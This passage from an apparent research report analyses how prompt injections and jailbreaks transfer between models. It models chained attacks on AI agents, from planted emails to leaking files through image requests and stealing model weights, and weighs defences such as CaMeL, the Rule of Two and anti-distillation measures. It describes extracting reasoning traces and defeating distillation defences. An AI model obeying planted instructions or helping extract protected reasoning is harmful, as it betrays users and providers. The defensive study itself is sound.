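In the fourth paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attacks from a public contest in which 464 people tried to trick 13 models. They reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

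| Attack worked on or was tuned on | Target | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (GCG injections) | Larger Qwen3 models | 22% to 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (GCG injections) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% |
| Qwen3-4B (GCG injections) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% or 7.7%, depending on the version of GCG |
| GPT-5-mini (memory attacks) | GPT-5 | 0% to 70%, depending on the memory system |
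| Qwen3-8B (GCG jailbreaks) | o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% and 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (best jailbreak method) | o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0% and 71.3% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (contest injections) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (contest injections) | All the other models | 44% to 81% |

Attacks transfer better between models in the same family. GCG's injections remained largely effective on larger Qwen models but almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude. GCG often produces strings of unrelated words and symbols that exploit one model's quirks, which may be why its injections rarely work on a different family.

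Yet the jailbreaks from Qwen3-8B show that an unrelated model can sometimes be good enough for developing attacks. GCG's jailbreaks transferred poorly from that model too, but the paper's own method succeeded in most cases against the same two targets. Those targets date from 2025, and the method produced jailbreaks, so its success rates are weak evidence of how well injections would work against current agents.

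The contest results suggest that a weak copy has limited value. Injections that succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time but never on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that succeeded against Opus worked widely, though there were only 44 of them. The contest may have made transfer look easier than it is, because people could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. Some successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

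Small differences in the surrounding software can also stop an attack. When the agent searched its memory for relevant passages, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 70% on GPT-5. With a memory product called Mem0, the success rate fell from 85% on GPT-5-mini to zero on GPT-5. *Trojan Hippo Bench* attributes this drop to Mem0 requiring more precise formatting. Someone who stole only the model's weights might therefore still need to know how a particular product uses the model.

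Hofer and colleagues also tested whether access to the weights helped attackers. They compared GCG with TAP, a method in which one language model writes injections in ordinary English and revises them using only the target's responses. TAP succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 24% for GCG. In a smaller test, choosing replacement tokens at random worked about as well as using the weights to choose them.

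Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in less than 5% of attempts when it could query the model directly, but its best version broke 30% of the test tasks at least once in four independent rounds. GCG's transferred injections succeeded less than 1% of the time in the main test. For injections into agents, a stolen copy may therefore be more useful for testing attacks privately and without limit than for computing them from its weights.

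Some searches that use the weights also produce results that an API can't accept directly. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model, which allows finer changes than replacing whole words. They then had to convert the result back into text before trying it on another model. Their study covered 46 models, and they report some transfer between models.

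None of these studies tested an attack on a model that a rival had distilled on a large scale from Claude or GPT. The most relevant experiment would be to tune attacks on such a model and then try them on the original.

### Which links attackers have used

| Link | Evidence | Seen in real attacks? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server flaw to stolen weights | Wiz's analysis of Triton | CISA listed no exploitation in August 2025 | Yes, for servers with the update |
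| Injected agent to publishing credential | Khan's test and the unauthorised Cline release | Yes for the credential's misuse, probably for the injection | Yes |
| Stolen key to resold model access | Unit 42's investigations | Yes | No single flaw to fix |
| Resold access to copied model | Anthropic's account of distillation campaigns | Yes, according to Anthropic | Anthropic bans accounts, but new ones replace them |
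| Copied model to attack on the original | Experiments by Angell and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and others | Shown only by researchers | No general fix |

The links with the best evidence from real attacks are also the easiest to notice. A stolen key produces a bill, and an unauthorised release leaves a public record. But an attacker who practises on a copy of the model does so on their own computers. When the attack reaches the provider, it looks like any other prompt, and nothing in the logs shows where the attacker developed it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't practise this way.

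## How to model threats that come in chains

Many security teams score each known flaw by severity and fix the worst ones first. Suppose one flaw is that a chat page can load images from any domain. A tester who looks at that flaw alone will probably call it minor, because loading an image rarely harms anyone. But if the page belongs to an assistant that reads private files and strangers' emails, an attacker can inject an instruction that sends the files out through an image request.

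The low score is correct because the rule does little harm without the injection. In the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce, the last thing the researchers needed was an expired domain on a list of approved image sources. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the domain cost $5.

### What a severity score leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. The base score, which vendors typically publish, covers only the properties of a flaw that are the same wherever the software runs. FIRST, the non-profit that manages CVSS, warns in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) against using this score alone to assess risk. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* likewise states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

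Combining the scores arithmetically doesn't help. For version 4.0, FIRST asked experts to compare 270 groups of flaws, then ordered the groups by severity with an algorithm normally used to rank chess players. The resulting scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying the scores of four flaws doesn't give the chance that an attacker can exploit all four.

Version 4.0 does record some of what matters in a chain. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that must already be in place for an attack to work. Analysts also rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. These separate ratings replace the older "Scope" metric, which Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database scored differently for EchoLeak. The guide also has a section on chained flaws, but an analyst has to find the chain before scoring it.

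OWASP is drafting a scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. It starts from the CVSS base score, C, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

score = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for properties such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

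In one OWASP example, a flaw's score rises from 2.1 (low) to 7.1 (high), which corresponds to an F of about 6.5 if T is 0.97 and M is 1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, because fixing the flaw alone would leave most of the risk. A permissive image rule could get a high score in this way.

But AIVSS still scores one flaw at a time. Its scores also can't reflect that a safeguard elsewhere has made a flaw useless to an attacker, because even the strongest safeguards lower a score by only a third. In OWASP's example, the score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7. OWASP describes the multiplier used for this reduction, 0.67, as provisional.

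### How OWASP's lists divide up a chain

OWASP also publishes ranked lists of AI risks. EchoLeak involved at least three of the ten risks in its 2025 list for language models, which Sotiropoulos sets out in a slide presentation. The email was a prompt injection (first on the list), the image link exploited improper output handling (fifth), and the result was sensitive information disclosure (second). If a different team were responsible for each risk, each could decide that its own part was tolerable.

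The ranking can also mislead a team about what to fix first. In the 2026 edition, OWASP kept the ten categories but moved improper output handling to last place, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A team working down the list would address output handling last, even though fixing how Copilot handled links and images would have stopped EchoLeak.

For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP compared its experts' votes with thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first, but incident counts alone would have left it off the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Chains may also lower the count, because a database that files each attack under its outcome would record an injection that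 ends in a leak only as a leak.

The 2025 edition dropped the separate entry for model theft. In the 2026 list, copying a model through its API comes under "unbounded consumption", along with overloading a service and running up its bills. A chain that leads from a leaked API key to a copied model therefore spans two headings.

OWASP's separate list for agents, released in December 2025, focuses more on how attacks spread. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of its first entry, goal hijacking. The eighth entry, cascading failures, concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin" (OWASP, quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*).

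TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes how the risks on the list can follow one another. An attacker hijacks an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, the failure spreads, and people trust the agent too much to stop it. This sequence is useful to discuss in a planning meeting, but to find out whether it could happen in a particular company, someone has to work out what each step requires, such as which tools the hijacked agent can reach.

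### MITRE ATLAS and the promptware kill chain

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes each attack by its tactics and techniques. A tactic is an intermediate goal, such as getting a password, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Its case studies show how attackers combined techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with industry partners had added more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies.

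In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to study four attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that someone had slipped into an unauthorised release of Cline. In one case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet and could read the agents' settings files, which held credentials for other services. The other attacks used a poisoned add-on, a malicious link, and a web page with planted instructions. MITRE lists defences against most of the techniques, such as tighter permissions for the agent and human approval of its actions, but doesn't say whether OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaws.

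MITRE drew all four attacks as a single graph and looked for the most common techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the techniques attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques". Prompt injection was among the most common. But blocking a common technique stops an attack only if the attacker has no way around it. The malicious link changed the agent's settings through a forged web request, so a defence against planted instructions might not have stopped it.

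A kill chain is a list of the stages an attack can go through. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed a seven-stage kill chain for "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input |
| 2. Privilege escalation | A jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals |
| 3. Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model work out which files and tools it can reach |
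| 4. Persistence | The instruction survives in a mailbox, a document or the assistant's memory |
| 5. Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker |
| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users |
| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or money, runs code, or does other harm |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. For example, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the model would carry out the request anyway. Command and control, however, requires both persistence and an assistant that can fetch the attacker's text from the internet.

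Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None went through more than five stages. The paper's summary says at least 21 reached four or more, but its table of cases supports a count of 22: none of the three from 2023, seven of the twelve from 2024, and 15 of the 21 since then.

The researchers conclude that attacks have grown more elaborate. But they chose prominent cases, only three of them from the first year, so the trend may partly reflect which attacks received attention. The number of stages is also a poor measure of harm. EchoLeak has four, partly because an email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence, while the attack that stole files through Claude Cowork has three.

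The scheme's main practical lesson is to plan for the later stages. Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) quotes the researchers' advice to assume that initial access will occur and to break the chain afterwards. A company that follows this advice relies less on keeping every malicious email away from the model.

A kill chain follows one prompt through a single sequence of steps, which makes it less suitable for chains that branch or involve other kinds of attack. Brodt and colleagues exclude ordinary software exploits from their definition of promptware, so it doesn't cover the attack on Triton servers, which began with a revealing error message. It also doesn't cover copying a model through fraudulent accounts.

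### A small attack graph

An attack graph can show several chains at once. It consists of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). In the version used here, each node is something the attacker has, and each edge is a step that gives the attacker something else. A step works only if its preconditions hold.

One step in an attack can create the precondition for a later one. In an example from *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), an injected prompt makes a system turn off its input checks, and the system then accepts malicious data it would otherwise have rejected. *ATAG* (2025) describes software that builds attack graphs from rules about preconditions. Under its rule for data leaks, an agent is vulnerable only if it lacks an input filter and meets other conditions.

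In this example, a company's agent reads outside email and answers employees' questions about customers. The agent's settings file contains a key to the storage where the company keeps its own model's weights. The attacker starts with only an internet connection.

| Step | What the attacker needs to have | What the attacker gains | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | An internet connection | Control of the agent | The agent reads outside email and obeys instructions in it |
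| Open control page | An internet connection | The storage key | The agent's control page has no login and shows its settings |
| Key theft | Control of the agent | The storage key | The agent can read its settings file and has a way to send data out |
| Record leak | Control of the agent | Customer records | The agent can read the records and has a way to send data out |
| Weights download | The storage key | The model's weights | The key works from any computer |

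Both chains start with the planted email and pass through the same node, control of the agent. The leak chain leads to the record leak, and the theft chain leads to the key theft and then the weights download. The attacker can also get the weights without misleading the model, by reading the key on the open control page, much as in the first OpenClaw case.

A set of edges whose removal blocks every route is called a cut. If the control page had a login, the company could stop both chains by removing one edge, the planted email. With the page open, one removal isn't enough, because the leak chain and the control-page route have no step in common. The smallest cut therefore has two edges, and three pairs work:

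- the planted email and the open control page
- the planted email and the weights download
- the record leak and the weights download

No other pair is enough. For instance, if the company fixes the control page and blocks the record leak, the attacker can still plant an email, steal the key and download the weights.

Matsuoka writes, "Not every mathematical cut is equally enforceable." The first two pairs rely on the model never obeying a planted email, which nobody can yet guarantee. The third is the best choice because ordinary software can enforce both parts. The company can stop the agent from reading customer records while it handles outside email, and make the storage key work only from certain machines.

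Sometimes one change removes several edges. The key theft and the record leak both need a way to send data out, so blocking every outbound path stops both. The attacker's only remaining route is the control page, which requiring a login would block. If data can leave through a permissive image rule, that supposedly minor rule helps expose both the customer records and the weights.

Matsuoka calculated the cuts for the scenario in which a dormant instruction makes many agents destroy data. Six conditions are common to every route, so removing any one of them is enough. For example, a separate program that reliably refuses unauthorised actions would block all the routes. Protected offline backups would also work, because the company could recover even though the first deletions would still happen. If the company can't guarantee the removal of any of the six conditions, it has to block the ways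 the instruction reaches and activates the agents, which takes two or three controls together.

### The probability of a chain

A graph shows which routes exist but not how likely an attacker is to get through. The probability that a chain of n steps succeeds is:

P(chain) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the chance that a step works, given that all the earlier ones did.

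The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not measured. An attacker emails an instruction to an assistant. The chance that the assistant reads the message is 0.9, the chance that it obeys is 0.02, the chance that a filter misses the attack is 0.3, and the chance that the exit is open is 0.5:

0.9 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0027

About one attempt in 370 succeeds. If the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

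1 − (1 − 0.0027)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

This calculation assumes that the exit has an independent chance of being open on each attempt, but few exits work that way. A rule about which images a page may load normally stays the same from one message to the next, so the 0.5 probably means that the defender doesn't know whether the exit is open.

If it is always open, each attempt has a 0.0054 chance of success, and the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 99.6%. If it is always closed, every attempt fails. The overall probability is half of 99.6%, or 49.8%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

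| Attempts | Exit open at random on each attempt | Exit always open or always closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 100 | 24% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A test of a single attempt couldn't tell these two situations apart.

### Fixed rules and probabilistic filters

An attacker can make up for a better filter by trying more often. Suppose the exit is open at random and the company improves its filter to miss 3% of attacks instead of 30%. The attacker then needs 2,567 attempts for an even chance of success, up from 257. The better filter helps a lot if the company notices failed attempts and blocks the sender, but much less if failures go unnoticed and sending another email costs nothing.

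A fixed rule can limit the total risk. If the exit is definitely closed, this chain fails every time, even if the filter misses everything. The company should therefore check the exit before refining its estimate of 0.5. If the exit is open, the risk over 1,000 attempts is 99.6%, and the company can then close it.

The 50% limit applies to one company. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts against each of ten companies, and each company's exit has an independent 50% chance of being open. The attacker then has a 99.9% chance of succeeding against at least one. If all ten use the same cloud product with the same image rule, that chance falls to about 50%, but if the exit is open, the attacker will probably succeed against all ten.

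Fixed rules also fail if they have gaps, as Copilot's link filter did in EchoLeak. An attacker who knows about such a gap can always get data out. A defender should put a zero in the formula only after checking that the rule covers every variant.

Most available defences don't reduce an attack's chance of success to zero. Brodt and colleagues sort 21 classes of defence by whether they prevent an attack, make it less likely, or limit the damage afterwards. They count only two as purely preventive. One more can be preventive if its rules are strict enough.

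### Where the calculation breaks down

The total depends heavily on numbers that defenders rarely know. In the original example, the assistant obeys 2% of the messages it reads. If the true figure is 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts falls from 93% to 24%. If it is 20%, success is almost certain.

Even a good test result leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 720 failed injections against Claude Code are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker's chance is no more than 1%, testers would need about 298,000 attempts without a success.

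OWASP's AIVSS document argues that assessing agents requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", because an agent may respond differently to the same input. The shift is sensible, but the scoring formula contains no measured probabilities. MITRE uses a technique's maturity as a stand-in for how likely it is in practice. Maturity records whether someone has demonstrated a technique or used it in a real attack, so it can help a team set priorities, but it doesn't give a probability such as 0.02.

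Steps may also depend on each other. The formula accounts for this only if testers measure each factor among attempts that got through the earlier steps. Suppose a filter misses 30% of all injections but 90% of those the assistant obeys, because the most persuasive injections look like normal business requests. The chance that an attempt succeeds then triples to 0.0081. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 24% to 56%.

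Adding a second model to check the first may not solve this problem, because the same wording may fool both. Brodt and colleagues warn that defences that require several agents to agree remain vulnerable to correlated failures.

Repeated attempts may not be independent either. If an assistant ignores an email, it will probably ignore 999 exact copies, so the 93% figure would be too high. An attacker who rewrites the email after each failure may do better with every attempt, in which case 93% would be too low. If the attacker has practised on a copy of the model, the company may see only the wordings that have already worked on that copy.

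Attackers can change routes as well as wording, as the EchoLeak researchers did when they moved from SharePoint to Teams. A probability calculated for the SharePoint route would have been little help in judging the danger from Teams. Defenders therefore need to look at the attacker's best remaining route, which may change each time they close one.

### Graphs too large to draw

A large company may have thousands of accounts, machines and connections. Even a modest graph can contain more routes than anyone could check by hand. If a chain has five steps and an attacker can carry out each in ten ways, there are 100,000 possible routes.

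Those routes use only 50 different edges, though, and a computer can find a smallest cut without listing the routes. The problem is harder when one control removes several edges, as closing the exits did. No known method quickly finds the cheapest set of controls for every such graph, so a large company may have to accept a good set that isn't the cheapest.

Databases make large graphs easier to use. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a tool for authorised-style security testing that stores an attack graph and retrieves one route at a time. Retrieving a single eight-step route, instead of giving the model all the notes from the test, cut the text by roughly 98%. The shorter input is easier for the model to process, but it doesn't show that the route works or that the graph is complete. MITRE has also built a searchable graph of ATLAS, though a company still has to add its own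 systems and permissions.

The most serious limit is that a graph includes only the steps someone has thought of. Before Aim Security's work, a graph of Copilot might well have left out the path from an approved image domain through Teams to an attacker's server. A cut calculated from that graph would have seemed to block every attack but left that path open.

Agents make chained threats harder to model because they can connect to new tools and data sources while they run, as Adversa AI points out. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is a living document, and the developers invite outsiders to propose attack chains as well as individual threats.

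Some cuts work better than others when the graph is missing edges. If the company in the example closes one exit, an attacker may find another that nobody had drawn. Removing the storage key from the agent's settings prevents a hijacked agent from sending the weights out through any exit, as long as the agent has no other access to them.

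## Which defences break a chain, and which conflict

To stop a leak, a company has to limit what its assistant can do after reading a stranger's text. Copying a model is harder to stop, because the copier is a customer collecting answers the provider meant to give. Few defences help with both problems, and some that make copying harder also make a hijacked agent harder to notice.

### Classifiers and training

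A leak begins with planted text, so the earliest defence is a classifier that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. Running an accurate classifier on everything takes a lot of compute. To reduce the compute needed for its classifiers against harmful requests, Anthropic used a lighter classifier to check every exchange and send the suspicious ones to a more accurate one. An honest request flagged by mistake in the first stage therefore gets a second check instead of a refusal. If the first stage flagged 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly upheld 2% of those flags, the system would refuse one honest request in 1,000.

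Developers can also train the model to keep to its task. In the "instruction hierarchy", which OpenAI researchers described in 2024, the model learns from examples to put less weight on orders in emails and web pages than on orders from its user. This method needs no second model, but an overtrained model may leave out text that looks like an order when it should have translated or summarised it.

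Both methods look better in fixed tests than against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The 720 failed attempts against Claude Code suggest that newer models resist far better, but a company still has to plan for an attack that succeeds.

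### Exits and Meta's Rule of Two

At the other end of the chain, a company can restrict where its assistant sends data. The software might remove images and outside links from replies, or refuse to open any address the model composed itself. A rule like this works however persuasive the injection is, but only for the routes it covers. The Copilot and Salesforce leaks used routes that the rules didn't cover.

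How much a list of approved sites limits an assistant depends on its job. An assistant that answers questions about a company's own files may not need to contact any outside site. One that books travel needs to contact many, and any of them could relay stolen data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a guideline from October 2025, applies the same thinking to the whole agent. It says that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

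- It processes input that its owner can't trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If the agent needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must approve its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property is broader, so it also covers an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instruction.

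An email assistant normally has all three properties. Its developer could let it read only messages from known senders, run it on a test mailbox with no real data, or have it draft replies for the user to approve. The last option keeps the most features but relies on the user to notice a bad action, which most testers in Anthropic's coding study failed to do.

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison pointed out that its diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", although an agent hijacked by prompt injection can do harm without access to private data. Meta agreed to change the label to "lower risk".

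Applying the rule by session also takes care, because the text of a stranger's email stays in the model's input after the model reads it. Removing access to the mailbox at that point doesn't make the session safe. Starting a new session helps only if nothing carries over from the old one, including notes in the agent's memory.

### One email task in three designs

Suppose a user types, "Send Dana the file she asks for in her latest email, at the address she gives there." An attacker sent that email under Dana's name, and a line in it tells the assistant to send the salary file to the attacker. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the email also chooses the next action, so it may follow that instruction.

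Willison proposed separating those jobs in April 2023. In the dual-model pattern, a "privileged" model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes information between them:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for Dana's latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as $EMAIL. The privileged model sees only the label.
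3. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts a file name and an address, which the controller stores as $FILE and $ADDRESS.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to send $FILE to $ADDRESS.

The planted line can't add a step, such as a search for passwords, because the model that chooses the steps never reads it. But it can change what the quarantined model extracts. If that model returns the salary file's name and the attacker's address, the controller will send the attacker the file, even though the plan hasn't changed.

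Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL to close this gap, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the two models but also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before any model reads the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags its contents as coming from an outsider.
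3. The quarantined model extracts the file name and the address, and both inherit the email's tag.
4. The interpreter opens the salary file, whose own tag lists the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending the file, the interpreter checks a policy written in ordinary code. The address came from an outsider and isn't on the file's list of readers, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

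If the email had asked for a public price list, the same policy could have allowed the request. Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags capabilities, after the tokens Hardy recommended for the compiler in his "confused deputy" example.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The first version of the CaMeL paper gave 67%. On a typical task, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, so it costs more to run.

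CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its policies cover, and someone has to write those policies. If they require the user's approval too often, the user will start approving without reading. CaMeL also can't stop a line planted in an email from making the quarantined model write a false summary, because a false summary breaks no rule about where data may go.

Some information can leak through the program's behaviour. If a program requests an outside image once for each item in a private list, whoever runs the image server can count the items. CaMeL also has trouble with a request like "do what my manager's email asks", because the privileged model would need the email's contents to write the program.

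FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described in 2025, handles more tasks of that last kind. It labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and lets the planning model read outside text when necessary. After that, the software treats the model's decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that the policy allows only for trusted decisions.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, since they seem to need each new screen before choosing their next action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) had the trusted model write a complete plan with branches for what the screen might show. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An attacker could still use a misleading button to make it follow the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

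Many products don't need anything this elaborate. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) includes a much simpler design in which the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never reads the result. A shop could use it to route customers to "track my order" or "start a return", and text planted in the order record would never reach the model.

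### Making a model harder to copy

CaMeL doesn't protect against distillation, because a distiller doesn't need to hijack an agent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged in June that current defences against distillation were insufficient. Providers can act when a distiller opens accounts, sends requests, receives answers or trains a model on those answers.

Identity checks are the first defence. AI News reported that Anthropic tightened its checks on education, research and start-up accounts after the campaigns it disclosed in February. Nobody has published how many fraudulent accounts such checks stop. The checks do little against a stolen API key, because the key belongs to a real company that has already passed them. They also slow down the students and small firms that these accounts are meant to help.

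The next defence is to limit request volume. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller can obtain. With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, Alibaba's campaign would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak, instead of about 3,500. But the limit wouldn't have affected the reseller network that sent fewer than six requests per account per day, and a developer running a coding agent can exceed it in a morning.

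Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and personal accounts with the traffic of a large company. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records.

Speed matters as much as accuracy here. By October, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At the rate of the average account during Alibaba's peak, an account would collect about 70 answers in two hours.

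Providers can also limit what each answer reveals, mainly by protecting the model's reasoning. Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second solved 71.8%. Anthropic now runs a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. The classifier's reported false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

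Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any of its safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, but the rare honest customer blocked by mistake also has to pay.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that these measures together cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the estimate might miss any method that evades its classifiers.

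The last option is to alter the model's output so that it is less useful for training other models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) describes antidistillation methods that "poison" reasoning traces in this way. In the best-known method, antidistillation sampling, the provider changes how the model chooses its words so that a student model trained on the text performs badly. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers.

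### What happens after reinforcement learning

Researchers usually test these defences by training a student on protected answers and measuring its performance straight away. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious competitor would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning.

To check whether that extra step is worthwhile, they trained small models on the same mathematics questions in different ways. These are average scores on three mathematics tests:

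| Student model | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Using both methods gave the best average for every model in the table. The researchers explain this by measuring how often a model gets at least one right answer in many attempts. If a student solves a hard problem 2% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common, but it has nothing to reward if the student never solves the problem.

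Distillation mostly supplies those first, unreliable successes, so the copied reasoning doesn't have to be very good. The later training will improve it.

The team then tested antidistillation sampling on the smallest Qwen model. They poisoned the teacher's answers at three levels, which cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. Straight after distillation, students trained on these answers did worse than one trained on clean answers. After reinforcement learning, those trained on the two lower levels of poisoning had almost caught up. Only the heaviest poisoning had a lasting effect, but no provider could sell a model that had lost 86% of its performance. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

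This result is weaker than it sounds, because even a perfect defence could barely have made a difference. For that student, clean distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored only 1.3 percentage points higher than reinforcement learning alone.

Their test of summaries is more convincing because it used Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 6.2 points from distillation. One model summarised the teacher's reasoning without the detailed mathematics. A weak "expander" model then used the summary and the final answer to write out what the full reasoning might have been. Zhang and colleagues had trained an expander for this, but Javaheri's team used an ordinary small model with no extra training.

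Right after distillation, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two did essentially equally well on the two harder tests. The expanded summaries sometimes hurt the student's performance more on the easiest test.

They repeated this with real summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they obtained the full traces with a variant of the replay attack, and the two kinds of training data again led to similar results. Google had already blocked that attack, so they had no full Gemini traces to compare. The team told all three companies, which approved publication. This method has no simple patch, because it uses only text the companies choose to show customers.

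By contrast, O'Shei reports that OpenAI's student models did better with exact traces than with summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. But the tests differed. OpenAI used coding and security tasks, "lightweight" reinforcement learning, and high-level summaries. Javaheri's team used mathematics and students with at most 3 billion parameters, and had a model expand the summaries first. Long coding tasks may depend more on details that a summary leaves out, but nobody has published a test that would settle this.

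Anthropic tested its own defences without any reinforcement learning afterwards, a weakness that Javaheri and colleagues illustrate with the company's August risk report. The 8.6-point advantage of full traces over summaries may therefore shrink once a rival continues training.

They argue more broadly that any answer useful to a customer is also useful to someone distilling the model. A mathematician who asks for a proof, for example, needs the same steps that a distiller wants. Leaving some out would annoy the mathematician, who could switch to a competitor.

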